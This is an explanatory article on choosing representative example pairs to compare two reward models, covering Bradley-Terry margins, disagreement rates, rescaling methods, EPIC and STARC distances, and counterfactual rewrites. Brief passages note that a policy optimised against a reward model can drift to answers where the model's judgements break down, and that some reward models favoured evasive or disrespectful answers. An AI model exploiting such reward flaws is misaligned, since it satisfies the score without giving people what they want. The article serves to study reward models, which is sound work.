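# Selecting representative examples to compare two reward models

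## What a reward model does, and why two are compared by example

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Developers train it to predict which answers people prefer, so answers that people would like better should score higher. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of shaping a language model's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The language model being adjusted is called the policy.

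A reward model can also be used without further training of the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists data filtering as a use. In all of these uses, the reward model stands in for people, and its errors affect what the policy writes. For example, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports that tuning summarisation models for factual accuracy made their summaries too short, while tuning them for general summary quality made the summaries too wordy.

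A developer choosing between two reward models has good reason to find out how they differ. One way is to run both on a pool, a large collection of prompts with paired answers, and pick out a few pairs that show where their judgements are similar and where they differ. These examples need to be read with some care, because the scores mean less than they appear to.

### How choices between two answers become a score

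Training starts from preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two candidate answers and, for training, a label marking the better one. People find it easier to compare answers than to grade them. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may still pick the better of two with confidence. The choice of pairs limits what the model can learn. Zhao notes that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusal but little about subtle truthfulness.

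The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top that produces a single number. It scores both answers in a pair. The first score minus the second is the margin, and the sign of the margin is the model's preference. A formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model turns the margin into a probability:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, a margin of 3 gives 95%, and a margin of −3 gives 5%. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the choices people made. The penalty on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the chosen answer. A margin of 3 for the chosen answer gives a penalty of about 0.05, and a margin of 3 against it gives about 3.05, so mistakes with large margins are penalized far more than mistakes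 with small ones. Zhao treats the curve as a workable approximation to labels that also reflect fatigue, task instructions and disagreement among raters. Using it doesn't require believing that human values really follow it.

The formula uses only the margin, so adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability. Suppose a model gives two answers the scores 2 and 1. If we add 10 to both, the margin is still 1, because (r1 + c) − (r2 + c) = r1 − r2 for any constant c, and the probability is still 73%. The training penalty does not change either, so no number of preference pairs could show which version is right. The constant can even differ from one prompt to the next. Because of this, when Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine the scores of several reward models, they had to add a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each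 pair toward zero.

A score of 4 therefore does not mean "good", and a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) also note in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* that the meaning of a score is unclear outside a comparison. Comparing two reward models requires looking at margins rather than scores, and even margins can be on a larger scale in one model than in the other.

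Arbitrary constants do not explain all of the difference between models, though. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a test of ten reward models that shared one frozen language model and one preference dataset, with only the small scoring layer trained separately. Their scores still differed by more than constant offsets.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled preference pairs on which it scores the preferred answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. Some benchmarks are stricter. *RMGAP* (2026) also reports best-of-N accuracy, which counts a prompt as correct only if the preferred answer outscores every alternative. Malik and colleagues mostly compare one right answer with three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. Their labels are based largely on correctness, so a high score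 on their benchmark is not quite the same as agreement with people's tastes.

Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the answers each model picked out of 16. The score was a weaker predictor of results in RLHF. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, and a high-scoring reward model often failed to help when it and the policy came from different families of language models.

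For a comparison of two models, accuracy has a more basic gap. It is an average over pairs, and it carries no information about which pairs a model gets wrong. Call the two error rates e1 and e2, and let b be the share of pairs on which both models are wrong. Model 1 alone is wrong on e1 − b of the pairs, and model 2 alone on e2 − b. Since each pair has only two answers, the models prefer different answers exactly when one is right and the other wrong (leaving tied scores aside). Such a pair is a disagreement, and the disagreement rate is the share of the pool that disagreements make up:

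disagreement rate = (e1 − b) + (e2 − b) = e1 + e2 − 2b

The two models' accuracies determine their error rates, e1 and e2, but only limit the overlap b. The overlap is at most the smaller error rate and at least the larger of 0 and e1 + e2 − 1. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies these limits to pairs of language models that judge the same claims. It also gives the overlap as e1·e2 + ρ·√(e1(1 − e1)·e2(1 − e2)), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. For two reward models that are each 80% accurate, the possibilities are:

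| How the errors fall | Both wrong | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same errors | 20% | 0% |
| Errors correlated at 0.25 | 8% | 24% |
| Independent errors | 4% | 32% |
| No shared errors | 0% | 40% |

The 0.25 is the correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured between the text outputs of pairs of models on false claims. Judging claims is a different task from scoring answers, so the 24% is only a rough guide to how often two reward models might disagree. Two models with unequal accuracies must disagree on some answer pairs. If one is 90% accurate and the other 70%, they disagree on at least 20% of pairs and at most 40%.

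Models with the same accuracy can differ in how often they disagree. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained the same image classifier several times on the same data and got about 91.7% accuracy each time. Two runs disagreed on about 8% of the test images with the ordinary randomness of training left in, and on none when all the randomness was removed, though accuracy stayed the same. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, conclude more broadly that accuracy alone cannot show whether two systems use the same strategy. In their experiments, image classifiers made errors similar to one another's, but the overlap with human errors was little above chance. Two reward models could likewise agree and both be wrong.

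Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. The models' accuracies were nearly equal (a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.8 points on one summarising task). Yet two models whose pretraining had used different seeds chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. A user of best-of-n would often get a different answer depending on which model was used, though this figure is not a disagreement rate in the sense above, because 16 candidates leave more room for different choices than two do.

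*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports how different reward models ranked a long list of things and concepts by greatness. The average rank correlation between two models, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.55. Kendall's τ is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.55 means the models disagreed on the order of a little over a fifth of pairs. The correlation between the models and human raters was 0.29, which means they disagreed on more than a third of pairs.

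A ranking by accuracy can reverse on the pairs where models disagree most. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, tested ten reward models on the pairs where their rescaled margins differed most. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 served as adjudicator, deciding which answer in each pair was better. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the RewardBench 2 table with 84.1, came last, matching the adjudicator on 24.9% of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scores 75.8 on the benchmark, came first, matching it on 91.6%. This does not make the benchmark wrong, since the pairs were chosen to be extreme and the verdicts came from a single language model. But a developer could not have predicted the reversal from the benchmark scores alone.

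### Three uses for a handful of examples

Examples can show what the average leaves out, but which examples to pick depends on what the reader wants to know. People tend to ask for a small "representative" set without deciding what it should represent.

To show what a reward model typically responds to, a set of examples has to represent the model's general pattern of behaviour. Jiang and colleagues looked for such examples by having a language model rewrite answers to change one attribute at a time, such as harmlessness or length. They then picked the pairs of answers on which the rewrites shifted the scores in the way most typical of the model. In one example, which involves a request about the owner of a phone number, two reward models with the same architecture but different training data both preferred the answer that withheld private information. Both reversed their preference when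 the answer became less sensitive or less informative, but only one also did so when it became less appropriate in manner or less assertive. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the other model had the more trustworthy basis for the same choice. One example is limited evidence for that conclusion, but a search for disagreements between the models would have missed this pair.

A reader who wants to see where the two models disagree needs a different rule, because the set has to represent the disagreements. A random draw from the pool does this poorly. If the models disagree on 10% of the pool, ten random pairs will contain one disagreement on average, and about a third of the time they will contain none. Luo and colleagues instead take the pairs with the largest difference between the models' margins. This fills the set with sharp contrasts, but it doesn't show how common each contrast is, and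 all ten pairs could show the same quirk.

Finding out which model is closer to people requires human labels on pairs chosen at random, not picked for being striking. The sample can be limited to pairs on which the models disagree, since a label on a pair where they agree counts equally for or against both. Here "representative" has its statistical meaning, which is that proportions in the sample estimate the proportions among all the disagreements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling the choices of many evaluators does not recover a neutral human preference. The result depends on whom the researchers sampled and how the method combines their choices, so the labels can show only which model is closer to the people who supplied them.

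### One pair, two models

In an invented example, two reward models, A and B, score two answers to the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" Answer 1 is "Ten minutes." Answer 2 is "It depends on the size of the egg and how cold it is, but somewhere between nine and twelve minutes usually works."

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Margin | Probability for answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
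| Model A | 2.1 | 0.9 | +1.2 | 77% |
| Model B | −3.0 | −2.6 | −0.4 | 40% |

Model A prefers the first answer and model B prefers the second, so they disagree on this pair. Adding 5 to each of B's negative scores would give 2.0 and 2.4, with the same margin and the same 40%, so the negative scores do not mean that B rates both answers as poor. If a person prefers "Ten minutes", A is right on this pair and B is wrong. The pair does not show why the models disagree, because answer 1 is both shorter and more certain in tone than answer 2, and either property could explain the two margins.

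## Building the pool and putting two models' scores on one scale

The egg example left two explanations open, and only more pairs could distinguish between them. Those pairs come from the pool, so the selected examples can represent only what the pool contains. If the pool has no medical questions, no selection rule will show how the two models differ on medical advice.

### Prompts, answers and pairs

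The mix of prompts affects how often two models seem to disagree and on which topics. Suppose they disagree on 30% of pairs with maths prompts and 10% of all other pairs. In a pool that is 10% maths, they disagree on 12% of pairs, and a quarter of those disagreements concern maths. In a pool that is 30% maths, the same two models disagree on 16% of pairs, and more than half of those disagreements concern maths.

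Public preference datasets vary at least this much. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the examples in five of them by type of task. Requests for information made up 51% of one dataset and 37% of another, where maths made up 29%. A third consisted entirely of code. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning were rare in all five.

A developer with records of real use should probably start with prompts from those records. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their benchmark prompts from unreleased conversations between people and language models. They also found that RLHF went markedly worse when a reward model's training prompts differed in kind from those used to train the policy, which is a reason to test on prompts like those the policy will receive. Luo and colleagues combined prompts from six benchmarks, including school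 maths, programming and multiple-choice knowledge tests, and automatically rewrote them to be harder and more varied. Their pool is broad, but it is probably more informative about difficult test questions than about everyday requests.

The comparison also depends on which language models write the answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports how well reward models separated right answers from wrong ones for each language model that wrote them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With answers from Llama-3-8B, the reward model Nemotron-4-340B scored 0.658 and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 0.562. With answers from Claude 3 Haiku, they scored 0.561 and 0.550, so most of the gap disappeared. If the aim is to choose a reward model for a particular policy, that policy should write many of the answers. Using several language models gives a wider view. Luo and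 colleagues used 20, picking five at random for each prompt.

Five answers to a prompt make ten pairs, so 1,000 prompts give 10,000 pairs. These give less information than 10,000 pairs from separate prompts, because a single strange answer appears in four of its prompt's ten pairs. The simplest way to estimate rates is to draw one pair at random from each prompt. A later search for striking examples can still use all ten.

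The Magpie datasets, which *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) used for training, contain five answers to each prompt and pair the one that a third reward model, ArmoRM, scored highest with the one it scored lowest. Such pairs tend to be easy, so two models will usually disagree less on them than on random pairs. The pairs also favour whichever model is more like ArmoRM. Malik and colleagues instead produced some of their wrong answers by instructing a language model to make subtle factual mistakes. This helps when a benchmark needs clear labels, but the mistakes may not be typical of the ones a policy makes by itself.

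### Duplicates, ties and prompts seen in training

Duplicates give some prompts extra weight and can fill a small selection with copies of one case. Combining public datasets can easily introduce them. Djuhera and colleagues found substantial overlap between two of their five datasets. Removing exact copies is simple, but near-copies require a rule. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a rule for finding training prompts that overlap with test prompts, which would also work within a pool. Two prompts match if they are identical after normalisation, or if they share a run of words and something specific, such as a quoted title or a named person. The rule ignores overlap in single words because counting it would flag long writing prompts that merely use the same academic phrases. It misses prompts that ask the same thing in different words, but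 clustering can handle those later.

Ties are harder to handle, because the sign of a reward model's margin may mean very little when two answers are almost identical. Suppose a fifth of the pool consists of such pairs and each model's preference on them is effectively an independent coin toss. The models will disagree on half of them, which adds 10 percentage points to the disagreement rate. If they disagree on 10% of the remaining pairs, the overall rate is 18%, and more than half of the disagreements are noise. Existing datasets may have this problem. Djuhera and colleagues scored the labelled pairs with a separate reward model, which agreed with the label only 70–80% of the time in four of the five datasets. They suggest near-identical answers as one cause, though errors in the labels or in the reward model could produce the same figure.

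Some pairs that a person would call a tie are worth keeping, because they can reveal a preference that people have no reason to share. For example, a reward model might strongly prefer "red" to "green" as an answer to "Name a color of the rainbow". Malik and colleagues include questions like this one, which has seven right answers, and check whether the margin between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. A reasonable rule is to drop pairs whose texts differ only in spacing or punctuation, keep the rest, and count separately the pairs on which both models have very small margins.

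If only one model saw a prompt in training, the comparison is lopsided, because that model may have learned which answer people preferred. *RewardBench* (2024), the predecessor of RewardBench 2, lists as a limitation that some models may have trained on data from the AlpacaEval and MT-Bench tests. When the training data are public, a search for shared text can find many of the prompts that a model has seen. Lambert describes matching runs of several words, or fixed stretches of around 50 characters. When the data are secret, one can rewrite the prompts, as Luo and colleagues did.

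It is hard to predict which way the overlap will shift the results. Liu and colleagues learned after training their models that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with RewardBench. When they removed the affected pairs from the main source of the overlap and retrained, the scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger one. They suspect that the removed pairs had preferences that conflicted with the benchmark's, but did not confirm this. Since the direction is uncertain, marking the overlapping prompts and computing the main results with and without them seems better than applying a correction.

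### Why raw margins cannot be subtracted

Once both models have scored the pool, each pair has two margins, one from each model. Their signs show whether the models disagree, even without rescaling. Rescaling matters for the discrepancy, which measures how far apart the two judgements are.

Multiplying all of a model's scores by 3 triples its margins but leaves its preferences and pairwise accuracy unchanged. Training can also put different models' margins on different scales. For example, Liu and colleagues tested a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that divides the margin by a constant T before converting it to a probability. With T = 2, a margin of 2 gives the same probability as a margin of 1 in the ordinary version. The two versions scored almost the same on RewardBench, 93.7 and 93.8, so similar accuracy is not evidence of similar scales.

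Subtracting one model's margin from the other's can mislead even when both models use the ordinary formula to convert margins to probabilities. Margins of +12 and +8 differ by 4, although both models are almost certain of the same answer. Margins of +2 and −1.9 differ by only 3.9, but the models prefer different answers, with probabilities of 88% and 87%.

### Four remedies, and a pair of examples that change places

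*Min-max scaling* divides each margin by the range of the model's scores over the pool:

scaled margin = margin / (highest score − lowest score)

Luo and colleagues use this method, and *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) applies it alongside a common accuracy measure when comparing reward systems of different kinds. The method's weakness is that two scores set the scale for the whole pool. The range also includes the arbitrary constants that can differ from prompt to prompt, so a model whose constants vary a lot will have a wide range and small scaled margins, whatever its preferences are.

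*Dividing by the standard deviation of the margins* avoids the second problem, since the constants cancel within each pair:

scaled margin = margin / s, where s = √(average of margin² over the pool)

This version measures spread around zero rather than around the mean, because subtracting the mean could reverse the sign of a small margin and the mean depends on which answer comes first. The method gives both models the same typical margin, so it hides any real difference in confidence. If one model is nearly indifferent across the whole pool, the division will make its weak preferences look as strong as the other model's.

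*DARC* (2026) combines several reward models after subtracting each model's mean score on a prompt and dividing by its standard deviation on that prompt. This is reasonable with many answers per prompt, but with only two, the standard deviation is the size of the margin divided by √2, so every scaled margin is +1.41 or −1.41. Every disagreement then has the same discrepancy, so the scaled margins can't be used to choose between disagreements.

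*Ranks* replace the size of a margin with its place in the pool:

scaled margin = sign of margin × share of pairs whose margins are no larger in size

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma by the ranks of their scores rather than by margins. An extreme score hardly affects ranks. However, if thousands of margins lie between 0.1 and 0.2, ranking spreads them out as if their differences mattered, and it places a huge margin just one place above the next largest.

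*Bradley-Terry probabilities* use the formula from training, and the discrepancy is the difference between the two probabilities:

discrepancy = | 1/(1 + e^(−margin A)) − 1/(1 + e^(−margin B)) |

Preference probabilities computed from score margins are easy to interpret, and one pair's value doesn't depend on the rest of the pool. They are misleading if the model was trained with a different formula from the one used to compute them, or if the model is overconfident. They also hide differences between large margins, since margins of 6 and 12 both come out as near certainty. With some human labels, a developer can divide each model's margins by the constant that best fits its probabilities to the labels.

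The choice of method can change which example a reader sees. In an invented case, two pairs have these margins:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair P | +6 | −1 |
| Pair Q | +2 | −2.5 |

The models disagree on both pairs. A's scores span 20 points over the pool. B's span 32, or 5 without one extreme answer. With that answer included, min-max scaling gives P a discrepancy of 6/20 + 1/32 = 0.33 and Q a discrepancy of 2/20 + 2.5/32 = 0.18. Without it, P's discrepancy is 6/20 + 1/5 = 0.50 and Q's is 2/20 + 2.5/5 = 0.60. Suppose the standard deviations are 4 for A and 1 for B.

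| Method | P | Q | Pair chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw margins | 7.0 | 4.5 | P |
| Min-max, with the outlier | 0.33 | 0.18 | P |
| Min-max, without the outlier | 0.50 | 0.60 | Q |
| Standard deviation | 2.5 | 3.0 | Q |
| Bradley-Terry probabilities | 0.73 | 0.80 | Q |

Under min-max scaling, one answer in neither pair determines whether P or Q is selected. It would affect the standard deviation much less. In a pool of 10,000 pairs, one margin of 30 would raise B's standard deviation from 1 to about 1.04, and Q would still come first. Ranks would also barely change, though the ranks of P and Q depend on the other pairs in the pool.

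For two models trained with the ordinary formula, Bradley-Terry probabilities seem the best place to start. Repeating the selection with the standard deviation is useful because pairs near the top of both lists are less likely to be there due to the scale. It also helps to check an outlier before removing it, since it may come from an empty or garbled answer or be a real quirk of the model.

### Distances between whole reward functions

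Before looking at individual pairs, we can ask how far apart the two models are overall. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied this question for programs that act in an environment, such as a maze. There, a reward function gives a number to each transition, meaning a move from a state s to a state s′ by an action a. Two reward functions can give quite different numbers and still reward the same behaviour, so a useful distance has to ignore differences that don't affect which behaviour is rewarded.

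Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC. It starts by removing a kind of difference known as potential shaping. Shaping gives every state a value Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Along a route these additions largely cancel, so the best behaviour stays the same. EPIC removes them by adding averages over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A:

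C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

It then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a sample of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 when the adjusted rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated. Multiplying either reward function by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

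In a small grid, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0 between two reward functions that looked different but were equivalent. They found a distance of 0.27 between two others that led to the same best route when moves were reliable, but to different routes when the program could slip. In a maze, they compared four learned reward functions with the true one. Two were close to it, at 0.04 and 0.07, and programs trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The other two were at 0.57 and 0.78, and programs trained on them did badly.

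The same study shows that a poorly chosen pool can make a bad reward function look close to the true one. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true one except near a single remote spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. When the sample came from random movement, which rarely reached that spot, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was only 0.017, but a program trained on Mirage performed about as badly as the worst of the others. With a sample that mixed random and expert movement, the distance rose to 0.40.

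*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a later family of distances that ignores more differences between reward functions than EPIC does. If an action can lead to several states, only the average reward over those states affects which behaviour is best, so STARC ignores how a reward function divides that average among them. After removing these differences, it divides each reward function by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. EPIC still counts these differences, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that it can therefore place two equivalent reward functions almost as far apart as possible.

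The STARC paper proves that a distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. More generally, the distance sets upper and lower limits on worst-case regret, where regret is the reward lost, as measured by one function, from following the other. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. In a simulated robot arm, where the distance had to be estimated from samples, STARC put four reward functions in the expected order. But it gave a distance of about 0.9, instead of 0, to one that was equivalent to the original, so the estimates were useful for ranking but much less useful as absolute values.

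Neither method was designed for reward models that score text, though part of the idea carries over. Such a model usually scores a finished answer, so the prompt is the only state, the answer is the only action, and no later rewards follow. Setting γ to 0 reduces EPIC's adjustment to subtracting the average score of answers to the same prompt. STARC's adjustment comes to the same thing. This also avoids a practical weakness of EPIC that Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, describe, which is that its averages can depend on many transitions nobody has sampled. With two answers per prompt, the adjusted scores are half the margin and minus half the margin, and their correlation is:

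ρ = sum of (margin A × margin B) / √(sum of margin A² × sum of margin B²)

Swapping the two answers in a pair or adding a constant to all of a model's scores on one prompt doesn't change this figure. It is a sensible measure of how similar the two models' margins are across the pool.

The guarantees about behaviour are harder to carry over. EPIC's guarantee requires the sample to cover the transitions that the trained policies will make. But a policy trained with a reward model may learn to write answers unlike any in the pool, and the two reward models could differ sharply on those answers, as Mirage and the true reward did at the remote spot.

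A single distance also doesn't show where the models differ. Suppose B's margins equal A's on 95% of pairs and are exactly reversed on the other 5%, all of them about medicine. If margins on medical pairs are about as large as elsewhere, the correlation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Suppose instead that B's margins are A's plus random noise on every pair, just enough to give a correlation of 0.90. If the margins follow a bell curve, the models disagree on about 14% of pairs, mostly ones where both margins are small. The distance is 0.22 in both cases, but a developer would want to know about the first problem much more urgently than the second.

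### A first table

It therefore makes sense to compute the disagreement rate and the correlation of margins together, for the whole pool and for each type of prompt, before selecting any examples. Sorting prompts into types should come before anyone looks at the scores, so that the results do not influence the categories. A table for an invented pool, with one pair per prompt, might look like this:

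| Type of prompt | Pairs | Disagreement rate | Correlation of margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | 5,000 | 10% | 0.95 |
| Maths and code | 3,500 | 12% | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | 1,000 | 30% | 0.58 |
| Requests that may call for refusal | 500 | 12% | 0.30 |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 12.8% | 0.87 |

The models disagree most often on creative writing. The last type of prompt is easier to overlook because its disagreement rate is the same as for maths and code, but its much lower correlation suggests that its disagreements involve large margins. These disagreements are worth reading closely, but they make up only 60 of the 1,280 in the pool, so a random draw of ten would include none of them about 60% of the time.

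Small categories also give rough estimates. A rate of 12% is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way with 500 pairs, and by about 9 with 50 pairs.

The gap between the two models' pairwise accuracies cannot exceed the rate at which they disagree, so the table gives an upper limit on the gap even without human labels. The limit is 12.8 percentage points on the whole pool and 30 on creative writing.

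## Selecting pairs that show what each model typically responds to

A table of disagreement rates shows where two models differ, but not which features of an answer move their scores. In the egg example, either length or certainty of tone could explain the margins. One way to separate them is to rewrite an answer so that only its length changes and score it again. Jiang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) do this for many attributes and use the results to choose which pairs to show readers.

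### From rewritten answers to a representative pair

The method starts from the reward model's own preference between two answers, so it needs no human labels. The chosen answer is the one the model scores higher, and the rejected answer is the other one. A language model, GPT-4o, rewrites each answer 15 times, changing one attribute each time, such as harmlessness, informativeness, relevance, neutrality or assertiveness. It makes the chosen answer worse on the attribute and the rejected answer better, so that the changes could reverse the model's preference. The reward model then scores all 30 rewrites.

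A perturbed answer is a *counterfactual* if it reverses the model's preference and a *semifactual* if it does not. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected answer 1.2. A less polite version of the chosen answer that scores 0.9 is a counterfactual, because it falls below the rejected answer. A less informative version that scores 1.6 is still above 1.2, so it is a semifactual. Counterfactuals and semifactuals together form a contrastive explanation, which shows the changes that reverse the model's preference and those that do not.

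The next step is to compute each attribute's *preference flip rate*, the share of pairs on which the rewrite for that attribute reverses the model's preference. Sorting the 15 attributes by flip rate gives the model's global ranking, which roughly shows what it generally responds to. Chosen and rejected answers have separate flip rates because making a good answer worse differs from making a bad one better.

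Each pair also has a local ranking. For rewrites of the chosen answer, it sorts the attributes by

rejected answer's score − perturbed answer's score

and for rewrites of the rejected answer by

perturbed answer's score − chosen answer's score

A positive value means the preference reversed. One of the two scores is the same for all 15 rewrites, so the local ranking follows the scores of the perturbed answers.

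A representative pair is one that is typical of a model's general pattern. The most representative pair is the one whose local ranking of attributes best matches the global ranking. Jiang and colleagues measure the match with Kendall's τ, here the share of attribute pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders.

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings near 0. The pair that represents one model is the one with the highest sum of the τ for the chosen answer and the τ for the rejected answer. For two models, the sum is the first model's τ plus the second's, using rewrites of only one of the answers.

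The method compares scores only within one model, so the two models don't need a common scale.

### A selection worked by hand

An invented example with four attributes shows how the sum works. Models A and B have these flip rates for rewrites of the chosen answer:

| Attribute reduced | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 60% | 20% |
| Certainty | 40% | 35% |
| Politeness | 25% | 10% |
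| Length | 10% | 50% |

A's global ranking is harmlessness, certainty, politeness, length, and B's is length, certainty, harmlessness, politeness. The next table shows how many points each rewrite took off the chosen answer's score in the two candidate pairs. Sorting by these drops gives the same order as the formula above.

| Attribute reduced | Pair 1, A | Pair 1, B | Pair 2, A | Pair 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
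| Harmlessness | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Certainty | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Politeness | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Length | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Four attributes make six attribute pairs. On pair 1, A's local ranking is harmlessness, politeness, certainty, length. This differs from A's global ranking only in the order of politeness and certainty, so five attribute pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, which gives τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. B's local ranking also reverses only one attribute pair from its global ranking, putting certainty before length, so its τ is also 0.67.

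On pair 2, A's local ranking matches its global ranking, so τ = 6/6 = 1. B's local ranking is harmlessness, certainty, length, politeness. Three attribute pairs are in the opposite order from B's global ranking (harmlessness and certainty, harmlessness and length, certainty and length), so τ = (3 − 3)/6 = 0.

Pair 1 has the higher sum, 1.33 against 1.0 for pair 2, which is the sensible result. Pair 2 is a perfect example of model A, but a reader who saw only that pair would think the two models were much alike, because their local rankings on it have a τ of 0.67 with each other. Their global rankings have a τ of −0.33. The local rankings on pair 1 also have a τ of −0.33, so that pair preserves the contrast between the models.

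The sum can be high even when one τ is low. A pair with τs of 1.0 for A and 0.33 for B would tie with pair 1, although it shows little of B's usual pattern. Choosing the pair whose lower τ is highest would avoid this.

### Results from three reward models

Jiang and colleagues tried the method on three reward models. Two of them, v1 and v2, had the same architecture and about 0.4 billion parameters, but different training data. The third was built on the language model Pythia and had 1.4 billion parameters. To analyze flip rates, they drew 500 comparisons at random from each of three datasets and kept those where all three models preferred the same answer. All three models then scored the same perturbed answers, so differences between the models could not come from the perturbations.

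They first checked how often the rewrites produced counterfactuals. They compared their method with Polyjuice, an earlier system for generating varied edits of a text, and with GPT-4o making 15 random changes. The table gives the share of pairs for which each method found a counterfactual for both answers.

| Dataset | Rewrites by attribute | Better of the baselines tested |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69% | 26% |
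| Helpfulness | 80% | 21% |
| HelpSteer2 | 33% | 4% |

The baselines mostly failed on the rejected answers, which they rarely improved enough to win. On HelpSteer2, even the rewrites by attribute reversed the preference on only 39% of pairs when they started from the rejected answer, compared with 83% when they started from the chosen one. A local ranking is still possible when a counterfactual is missing, because it depends on scores rather than reversals, but many of these pairs lack half of the explanation.

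The flip rates reflected a known difference between the models, since only v2 had trained on the harmlessness data. On chosen answers from that dataset, the global rankings of v1 and v2 had a τ of 0.16, meaning that about 42% of attribute pairs were in opposite orders, while the rankings of v1 and the Pythia model had a τ of 0.68. The attributes that most often reversed v2's preference included harmlessness, avoiding an answer, sensitivity and neutrality, as one would expect from its training. On the other two datasets, the τ between v1 and v2 was much higher, from 0.60 to 0.79.

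Two models can have a high τ and still differ greatly, because τ ignores the size of the flip rates. On rejected answers from HelpSteer2, the Pythia model ranked the attributes in much the same order as the other models but reversed its preference far more often for every attribute.

### Dog fights and a phone number

The most representative pair for v2 on the harmlessness data was about betting on dog fights. The model preferred an answer that avoided the question. Rewriting that answer to respond directly, to be more harmful or to be irrelevant reversed the preference. These are mostly the attributes at the top of v2's global ranking, so the pair shows what v2 typically responds to, as intended.

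Surprisingly, the evasive answer scored higher when GPT-4o added disrespectful language or false information. The rejected answer scored higher when it gained details about how to spot a winning dog, and one such version overtook the evasive answer. Flip rates would not have revealed the effect of disrespectful language, because raising the score of the answer that was already winning doesn't reverse the preference. Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation that a semifactual scoring above the original chosen answer counts the same as one scoring slightly below it.

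In a further analysis, two reward models with 8 billion parameters also preferred some disrespectful rewrites. The selected pair was most useful here for suggesting a hypothesis. It could not have shown how common the preference was or which models shared it.

The phone-number pair described earlier came from applying the two-model version of the method to v1 and v2. The five rewrites that most lowered v1's score made the answer worse in appropriateness, sensitivity, relevance, assertiveness and informativeness, and all five reversed v1's preference. The five that most lowered v2's score made it worse in sensitivity, informativeness, helpfulness, harmlessness and relevance, but only the first two reversed v2's preference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that v1 responds to manner and helpfulness rather than to the privacy problem.

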